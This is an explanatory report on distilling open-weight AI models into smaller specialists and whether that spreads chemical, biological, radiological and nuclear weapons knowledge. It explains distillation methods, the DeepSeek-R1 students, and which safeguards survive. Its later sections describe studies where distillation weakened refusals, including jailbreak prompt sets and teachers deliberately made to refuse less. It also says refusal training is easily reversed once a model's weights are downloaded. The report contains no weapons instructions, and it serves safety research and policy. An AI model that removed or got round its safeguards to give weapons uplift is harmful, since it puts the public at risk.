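# Distilling Open-Weight AI Models into Specialists and the Spread of Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Knowledge

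## What is the worry about open models and weapons knowledge?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep theirs on their own servers and sell access. Governments and researchers worry that a downloadable model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also worry that someone could use a large downloadable model to train a small one that is strong in a single hazardous field and lacks the original's protections against misuse.

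An early official warning came in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, wrote in *Public Safety* that releasing a model publicly could let a wider range of people, including malicious ones, use its existing capabilities and build on them to make more dangerous systems.

### Models, weights and access

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It uses a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished model's abilities in chemistry, French or tax law come from its weights, and anyone with a copy of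 them and suitable hardware can run the model.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describe two main stages of training. Pretraining gives the model its broad store of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most people who want to adapt a model could never pay. If the weights are public, they can start from the finished model and pay only for the fine-tuning.

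Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through a service run by its developer or a partner. They send requests to a company's server and receive answers, but the weights stay on the server. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek or Meta's Llama series. Access also varies within each category. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, and some groups publish their training data and code along with the weights. Most developers of downloadable models don't release their data and training code, so "open-weight" describes their models more accurately than the common label "open source".

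Open and closed models differ most in what the developer can do after release. A company that runs a closed model can log requests, look for patterns of misuse, ban an account, fix a weakness for every user at once, or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open release removes these options permanently. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can still take one down. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) states that people can modify open-weight models at will and use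 them without oversight, and that the models spread irreversibly.

Closed models have this advantage only while their weights stay secret. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards from some of the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they judged that the security of AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

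Open release also has large benefits, which is why the subject is contentious. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. Developers with little money can adapt one to a minority language or to legal drafting. Outside researchers can look for flaws they could not find through a company's interface, and some of AISI's safety research needs direct access to weights.

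Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their flagship models. They also use it to make specialist models, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Specialist models do well in one field, such as the life sciences, and are usually smaller than general models.

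Not all specialist models are distilled from larger ones. Biological AI tools learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and many cannot hold a conversation. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), their developers typically release them as open-weight models, and their small size makes them easier to train, share and modify. They raise many of the same questions as distilled language models, but any hazardous capability they have comes from the data and not from a larger model's answers.

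### Which safeguards travel with the weights

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts safeguards against misuse into measures inside the model, measures around it, and procedures such as checking who the customers are. For weapons knowledge, developers of language models have relied mostly on refusal training (inside the model) and screening classifiers (around it).

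In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so downloaded copies of the model include it, but it does not remove the model's underlying knowledge. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes it as a "thin behavioral layer" over what the model learned in pretraining. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, and AISI finds that this kind of safeguard is often easy to reverse with access to the weights.

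A screening classifier is a separate program that reads a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what looks dangerous. On a closed service, every request has to pass through it. Some people find wordings that get past the classifier, but they cannot switch it off, and the company can update it when it learns of a new trick. With an open-weight model, the classifier works only if the user chooses to run it. Some developers still publish one alongside their weights. AISI considers this worthwhile because it protects against accidents and unskilled misusers, and because businesses can build the classifier into their own products. Monitoring and account bans also depend on the developer running the service.

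A developer can also intervene earlier, by removing hazardous material from the data before pretraining. This is called pretraining data filtering, and it aims to prevent the model from ever acquiring the knowledge, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. AISI's researchers rate training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which the examiner has full access to the model. Filtering is hard to do well at the scale of the web, where a filter will miss some dangerous text and remove some useful text.

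Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Scientific American, September 2026) that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that developers control. An American company's classifiers, however good, protect only the company's own service.

### CBRN, dual use and uplift

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes both the weapons and the knowledge behind them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, defines CBRN risk as the risk that a model enables such attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or increasing the damage they could do.

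Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Understanding why a laboratory procedure failed can help someone develop a vaccine or grow a dangerous pathogen. A developer therefore cannot remove biology from a model without making it less useful for medicine. Classifiers often have only the wording of a request as evidence, and a graduate student and an attacker may use the same wording.

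Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. A model may therefore look alarming but give no uplift if it only repeats what any library holds. It may give considerable uplift by finding the mistake in a beginner's experiment, even if it reveals no secrets. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. They usually set harmless stand-in tasks because a realistic trial could break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

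Companies have written the idea into their rules for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, people with only a basic technical background, to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so a new model can cross the threshold even if an older public model already gives the same help. Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk that a release adds to what is already available, including older AI models. The same model can therefore give high uplift and add little marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add a little risk can add up to a substantial increase.

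Public research covers the four CBRN fields unevenly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a heading for "biological and chemical security", which aims to prevent pandemic-scale threats and keep weapons capabilities from novices. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and tests biology first because the potential harm is greater. Even chemistry gets less attention than biology in the evaluations that Bengio and colleagues reviewed.

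Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities at each major release, but lists nuclear and radiological ones among the subjects that need further study. OpenAI has since said this is because making a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of expertise, much of it secret, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get. It also said that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Biology has physical barriers too, but far more of the underlying science is in the open literature.

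OpenAI's reasons fit nuclear weapons better than radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The company promises only to research radiological risks further and discuss them with national security officials. The limited public record on both kinds of weapon is weak evidence that the risk is low, since governments may have findings they don't publish.

### The worry as a chain of claims

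The fear that distillation will spread weapons knowledge rests on five claims:

1. A large open-weight model holds hazardous knowledge.
2. Distillation keeps that knowledge in a smaller model.
3. The safeguards do not survive the transfer.
4. Nobody can recall the copy.
5. The copy gives real help to someone who would misuse it.

Each of these claims is empirical and can be true to a greater or lesser degree. The full worry requires all five to hold for the same model and the same kind of knowledge, so evidence that a distilled model is good at mathematics does not establish the second claim for virology. Some dangers do not depend on all five. For example, a person with enough computing power could misuse the large model directly, without distilling it. Distillation would make the knowledge available to more people, because a small model runs on cheaper hardware and is easier to share.

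For the first claim, the best-known warnings concern closed models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic added them because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Google DeepMind added them because a model had set off its early warning for chemical and biological risk. None of the three had proof of danger, and their findings do not automatically apply to open-weight models, which need their own tests.

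On the second claim, the Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as a transfer of capability "with minimal performance loss", and adds that scientific reasoning copied this way may matter in fields relevant to CBRN weapons. This possibility is worth investigating, but the Forum's brief includes no measurements of hazardous knowledge in a student model. A smaller model can store fewer facts, and it learns mostly from the outputs its developer chose to collect.

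The Frontier Model Forum also words the third claim carefully, saying that a copyist can reproduce a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures. A student model could in principle learn refusals from its teacher, since refusals are outputs like any others. Screening classifiers, however, are lost before any distillation begins, when someone downloads the teacher and runs it without them.

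The fourth claim is the least disputed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, treats it as settled, as do Bengio and colleagues. It is still unclear how much a takedown slows a model's spread, and how long an old copy matters once better models are available.

Experts disagree most about the fifth claim. Some argue that a novice with good instructions would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and that these obstacles, more than missing information, stop most people. Others answer that current models can also supply some of the practical know-how that used to come only from time in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues also report no agreement on whether AI mainly makes people who already have the skills more efficient or brings weapons within reach of people who have none.

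## How does distillation turn a large model into a small one?

Whether a small model can keep a large one's hazardous knowledge depends partly on how distillation works. Researchers developed the method on harmless problems such as reading handwritten digits. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave it its name and standard form. Rich Caruana and colleagues had already trained one small model to imitate a large group of models. When the 2015 paper appeared, the most accurate systems often averaged the outputs of many neural networks or used one very large network, and both were too slow and expensive to serve many users.

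Hinton and colleagues at Google thought people had been slow to explore distillation because they tended to equate a network's knowledge with its particular weights. That makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could hold the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as the way a model maps inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn from examples without copying the first network's weights.

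### Softened probabilities and the distillation loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation adds a number called the temperature, T, to this function. If zᵢ is the score of option i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

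In normal use T is 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, or "softens" them.

Suppose a teacher model is continuing the sentence "She poured the tea into a" and scores its three candidates, "cup", "mug" and "bowl", 4, 2 and 1. A student model early in its training scores them 2, 2 and 1, so it treats "cup" and "mug" as equally likely.

| | cup | mug | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
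| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Training works by adjusting the student's weights to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the student is. The distillation loss has two parts:

L = (1 − α) · H(correct answer, student at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

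H is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss. When there is one correct answer, H is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student assigns to it. If the correct word is "cup" and the student gives it a probability of 0.42, H is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match exactly. It is the sum, over all the words, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's. At T = 2, "cup" contributes about 0.31, "mug" −0.12 and "bowl" −0.07, for a total of about 0.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

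The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. At α = 0.9, the student's loss is 0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9 × 4 × 0.122, or about 0.53. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the correct answer than on the teacher. They multiplied the teacher's part by T² to keep the two parts in balance when a developer changes the temperature T, because the teacher's influence on the student's weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T². They wrote the teacher's part as a cross-entropy too. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this cross-entropy differs from the divergence only by a constant, so the student learns the same thing either way.

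If the student were trained only on the single right answer, it would learn that "cup" is correct and that "mug" and "bowl" are equally wrong, and training would keep pushing the probabilities of both towards zero. From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that "mug" is a reasonable second choice and "bowl" a less likely one, and training stops adjusting the student's probability for "mug" once it matches the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues gave an example from image recognition, in which a picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. These relative probabilities contain much of what a model has learned about how things resemble each other.

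The temperature matters because a good teacher model often assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at T = 1 they are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss.

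In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When researchers also trained the small network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely. So a small network can learn about something missing from its examples through the large network's probabilities, at least in a task this small.

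But a higher score does not prove that the student learned from the teacher's knowledge. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text for *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2026). Some students had a sham teacher that gave every option the same probability. These students often improved the most, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from discouraging overconfidence. When students did come to resemble a real teacher, they disproportionately copied its mistakes. Raising the temperature weakened the resemblance, which fits poorly with the original explanation of why softening helps. The text models were tiny and trained on Shakespeare, so the study is a poor guide to how much knowledge passes between today's large language models, but it does show why a distillation experiment needs a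 control group.

### Learning from what the teacher writes

An answer from a language model can run to thousands of tokens. *WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the direct extension of the 2015 method, in which the training program compares teacher and student at every position in a text and adds up the divergences. The usual measures of divergence go through the vocabulary entry by entry, so they ignore that "sofa" is closer in meaning to "couch" than to "apple". Na and colleagues got better students with a measure that accounts for such similarities. Most of these methods also need the two models to share a vocabulary, a limit that the method in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) is meant to remove.

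A simpler method uses only the teacher's written answers, not its probabilities. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict each answer token by token. Repeated answers can still convey the teacher's probabilities, though slowly. Over 100 attempts at the tea sentence, the teacher would write "cup" about 84 times, "mug" 11 times and "bowl" 4 times. However, the student may pick up the teacher's style and confident tone without its accuracy.

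Developers often train the student on the teacher's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For an arithmetic problem, the student then learns from the whole calculation, including places where the teacher checks a result or abandons a wrong approach, which the final answer alone would not show.

Both of these methods train the student only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues from its own text, as *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) points out. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it faces a situation it has not trained for, and its errors can compound. Song and Zheng cite earlier work on imitation showing that, in the worst case, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

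On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade answers the student writes. For each token in an answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to that token, given what the student had already written. In a common version, the token's grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the tea example, "cup" gets ln 0.84 − ln 0.42, or about +0.69, so training makes the student more likely to write it. The grade for "mug" is about −1.31, so that word becomes less likely.

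*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on the teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for success, is like playing without a coach and finding out only at the end whether you won. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves.

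The company illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher model gave the heaviest penalties to words that began a wrong line of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer no penalty because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text.

On-policy grading works only on text the student generates. A student that has not learned a subject will almost never produce the right terms for the teacher to reward, so Thinking Machines usually trains it first on documents or on text the teacher generated.

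### What access each method needs

Matching the full set of probabilities requires the teacher's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. On-policy distillation can work with just the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. Training on answers or traces requires only the text.

Open weights allow all of these methods, because whoever runs a model can read every score it computes. They also expose the activations, the intermediate values inside the network, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the data developers train students on when they have permission. A closed service usually returns only text, and companies typically hide the full reasoning traces, partly because some people collect them to train rival models without permission. With text alone, a developer can still give a student feedback on its own attempts, for instance by training a judge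 on the teacher's answers. Song and Zheng note that such a judge rates each answer as a whole and cannot recover the teacher's scores for the possible words at each step.

Even with full access, the developer must run the large teacher throughout training. With text, one group can generate the teacher's outputs once and publish them. Many such collections are public, so a developer can distil from a large model without running it.

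### How distillation differs from fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

Fine-tuning can use data from any source. It is also distillation if the data come from another model, but not if people wrote the examples.

Pruning and quantization shrink a model directly. Pruning deletes the weights or whole units that contribute least. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces a model with 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Both methods produce a smaller version of the same model that usually behaves much like the original, with some loss of quality. A distilled student is a separate network, which may have a different design and developer. It learns only from the teacher's responses to questions the developer chooses, so distillation suits specialist models. Developers often combine these techniques,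 for instance by quantizing a distilled model to fit it on a phone.

### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes long reasoning traces, together with six smaller models distilled from it. This public example made distillation from reasoning traces common. R1 has 671 billion weights, and the smallest student has 1.5 billion. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated about 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series. It used no reinforcement learning on the students.

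The scores below are the percentage of questions each model got right on a single attempt. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
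| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024, on both mathematics tests but did much worse than either on the science questions. In general, the students kept more of the teacher's ability in mathematics than in science, where answers depend more on knowing facts. Some of the mathematical ability did not come from the teacher, because the students with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters started from versions of Qwen already specialised in mathematics, as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records.

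DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It put a 32-billion-weight Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

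Other groups quickly built on this work. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists several public collections of worked solutions, the largest with 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on that collection won a prize in the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Another model, s1, learned from only 1,000 questions with traces and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition problems. Some groups also trained DeepSeek's students with reinforcement learning, a step DeepSeek had left out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that one group raised the score of the student with 1.5 billion weights from 28.9% to 43.1% on AIME, and another raised the 32-billion-weight student to 79.7%, level with R1. A later DeepSeek student with 8 billion weights scored 86%, well above the original R1.

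### Usual practice in 2026

On-policy distillation has since become a standard stage of post-training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. Part of its appeal is that it can outperform reinforcement learning with far less computation. The Qwen team reported that reinforcement learning raised a student model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised the same student's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

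Developers now often distil several specialists into one general model, the reverse of the process that worries governments. They first train copies of a model to excel in different fields, then use them all to teach a single student. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven such teachers, each of which scores the student's output in its own field by the probability it assigns to each token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve teachers, which provide probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The Solar developers gave up the chance of surpassing the teachers because they aimed only to match them. Song and Zheng caution that a student does not automatically keep the strengths of all its teachers.

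A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which a student of fixed size and training budget improved with better teachers, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, better teachers made the student worse.

Li and colleagues used one of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight models to teach a 1.5-billion-weight model that reinforcement learning had improved. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student lost its gains from reinforcement learning. In their other experiments, a teacher helped most when its choices of next token already overlapped with the student's and it had also learned something the student had not. Someone who wants a good specialist therefore has to find a suitable teacher and student, rather than simply pick the largest model available.

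### Why people build small specialists

Most reasons for distilling a model are ordinary. A small model costs less to run and answers faster. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights to produce each token, about 25 times as many as its smallest student has in total. At 16 bits per weight, R1 would fill about 1.3 terabytes of memory and the student about 3 gigabytes, so the student can run on a laptop without an internet connection. This also helps with privacy, because the user's text never leaves the device. A company that uses a model for one repetitive task, such as sorting thousands of customer emails a day, may not need one that can also write poetry and prove theorems.

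Thinking Machines observes that small models with stronger training often outperform larger general ones in their field, and cites a distilled model that extracts clinical information from medical notes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives other examples in a 2026 paper also called *Adversarial Distillation*. Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells business customers tools for making custom versions of its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3.

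Specialising a model can also weaken its existing skills. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, which no public model had been trained on. Training a small Qwen model on the documents gave it the new knowledge but made it worse at following instructions, so the company then used on-policy distillation to restore that skill.

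## What passes from teacher to student, and what is lost?

A student model can learn its teacher's way of solving problems without learning the teacher's facts, and it can improve at a task without copying the teacher's refusals. The evidence is clearest when researchers measure skills (such as multi-step calculation), stored facts and behaviour (such as refusing a request) separately, but few do. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that most distillation research reports a score on the target task and omits what the student lost elsewhere. The studies that do measure them separately mostly use harmless material, such as mathematics, finance and general knowledge.

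### Skills transfer more easily than facts

A model needs both facts and skill to answer a hard question, so an ordinary test score can't show which of them a student got from its teacher. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated the two by using an artificial subject. The facts were tables that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could know an entry only by memorising it. The skill was combining several look-ups in a branching calculation, which requires the model to return to an earlier result after working on something else.

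Tang and Yang trained students from different teachers using on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text the student writes. The students began with 20 tables and could do only simple chains of look-ups. One teacher had five more tables, while another had no new tables but could do branching calculations.

The skill transferred well. Across four small models, students of the skilled teacher solved an average of 79.1% of problems whose branching pattern had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing new to teach. The facts mostly did not transfer. Students of the more knowledgeable teacher answered 13.1% of single look-ups in the new tables correctly and solved 0.5% of the problems in which every step needed a new table. In a test with real material, distillation raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5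 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

Tang and Yang traced the difference to the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The 2015 method uses the forward version, which weights each possible token by the teacher's probability. On-policy distillation usually uses the reverse version, which weights each token by the student's. Suppose the next token can only be one of two digits, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. The forward version pushes up the student's score for the right digit more than 80 times as hard as the reverse version, which nearly ignores anything the student gives a very low probability, such as a new fact. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, much of the factual transfer came back, even on text the student had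 written itself.

The forward version can also slow the learning of facts, though, if the student has already had a lot of training. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with ordinary training on the same documents, using students with 1 billion weights. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall in students that started from random weights. In students that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, it improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts.

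He and colleagues attribute this to how certain the teacher is of each fact. By the end of pretraining, a student had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most certain and only 5% of those about which it was least certain. The facts left to learn were therefore mostly ones the teacher was unsure of, and on those, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as the original document would have. He and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using the teacher only where it was confident and the document everywhere else. Distillation therefore need not lose facts, although common methods tend to. That tendency is strongest when the student is already pretrained, which is how developers of specialist models nearly always start.

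### Why a small model can be a strong specialist

A student's size also limits how many facts it can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews estimates that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight. At 2 bits per weight, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights could hold about 168 gigabytes of facts, and the 1.5 billion weights of its smallest student could hold about 375 megabytes. The paper also cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

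No single field needs nearly that much. If a general model with 70 billion weights divided its capacity evenly among 100 fields, each would get the equivalent of 0.7 billion weights. A specialist with 1.5 billion weights that used half its capacity for one of those fields would give it slightly more, 0.75 billion. Real models don't divide their capacity so neatly, and a student that starts from a general pretrained model has already used much of its capacity on language and general knowledge. The arithmetic still shows why a model can be far smaller than its teacher and hold about as much knowledge of one subject, as long as its training is confined to that subject.

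Results in harmless fields are consistent with this. DeepSeek's smallest student was strong in mathematics but weak in science. CTGT, a company that sells specialised models to financial firms, trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS with 20 billion weights. According to CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the model's score on the FinanceReasoning test rose from 64.71% to 74.79%, and it runs on one graphics processor. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026), Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla of CTGT report that a version with 120 billion weights scored 83.61% on the same test, against 81.93% for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with the same limit on answer length.

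FinanceReasoning and competition mathematics both test calculation. High scores on such tests are weaker evidence about fields where success depends on knowing many particular details. A specialist in such a field would have to get those details from its pretraining, from documents, or from a teacher's answers that state them.

### Do small students only copy the style?

Some people doubt that distillation is as powerful as the scores suggest, because a small student may learn to sound like its teacher without gaining its abilities. There is good evidence for part of this doubt. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. On questions of fact, these students had picked up the teacher's confidence and gave fluent but false answers. Longer reasoning did not help, because it cannot recover a fact that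 the model never stored.

The same students also made errors in their reasoning. They sometimes reached the right answer, wrote that they would check it, and then switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same half-finished text, it kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. The students had learned from the teacher to check their answers, but not how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

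Yet most of DeepSeek's students did well on competition mathematics problems, where the answer is a number and confident phrasing doesn't help. Tang and Yang's students solved kinds of problems they had not been shown. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the probable origin of each sentence that distilled students write when they face new problems. Some are steps the student most likely learned from its teacher, and these are associated with better performance.

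Style and substance are also hard to separate when a model reasons in writing, because the way it organises a solution could be called style but also helps it solve more problems. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that a student gains from reasoning traces mainly by learning this organisation, which includes breaking a problem into parts, linking the steps and keeping a long derivation going. On this view, it matters less whether each fact in the trace is correct, and the paper's experiments include students that learned good reasoning habits from flawed examples.

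So the objection is mostly right about facts but mostly wrong about reasoning. It is strongest when the student is expected to know things that its own pretraining didn't cover.

### Refusals do not transfer reliably

Many models refuse harmful requests less consistently in other languages than in English. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training students on a teacher's refusals. They collected about 28,000 prompts in ten languages meant to draw out unsafe answers, had OpenAI's o1-mini respond, and fine-tuned three open-weight models on the responses. Then they tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

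The share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose in all three students. It went from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the last rise was small enough to be chance. The teacher's share was 3.1%. The students' scores in school mathematics also fell, by about 5 to 8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame the data. About a third of o1-mini's responses were long, careful answers that stayed just on the safe side of a sensitive topic, rather than plain refusals, and a small model may learn from them that the topic is open for discussion. When the researchers left these responses out, the share of unsafe responses fell below its starting level for Llama (to 5.9%) and Qwen (to 4.0%), but Gemma's, at 12.0%, was still more than double its starting level. Distillation might therefore serve as a defence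 if the developer chooses the data well. It is also unclear how much of the damage came from distillation itself, because earlier research they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless text written by people can also weaken refusals.

A different danger arises when the teacher's own safeguards are weak. König, Kazmi and colleagues (*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, 2026) measured how much of that weakness passes to a student trained only on harmless data. They took two models with about 7 billion weights, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and made each less likely to refuse requests, by varying amounts. Each weakened model then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the answers. A control student was trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful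 requests that each model answered unsafely.

| Teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Slightly weakened | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderately weakened | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strongly weakened | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Most strongly weakened | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues measure how much of the teacher's weakening passes to the student by dividing the student's change by the teacher's. For the most strongly weakened Qwen teacher, the result was about 61% ((60 − 6) / (92 − 4)). The Llama students took on almost none of the weakening until their teacher had nearly stopped refusing, and then took on 25–32%. With only 100 test requests, differences of a few points mean little. The most strongly weakened Llama teacher also produced garbled text about a fifth of the time. The researchers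 have not yet tested whether an equally large random change to the teacher would have done similar harm.

### Subliminal learning

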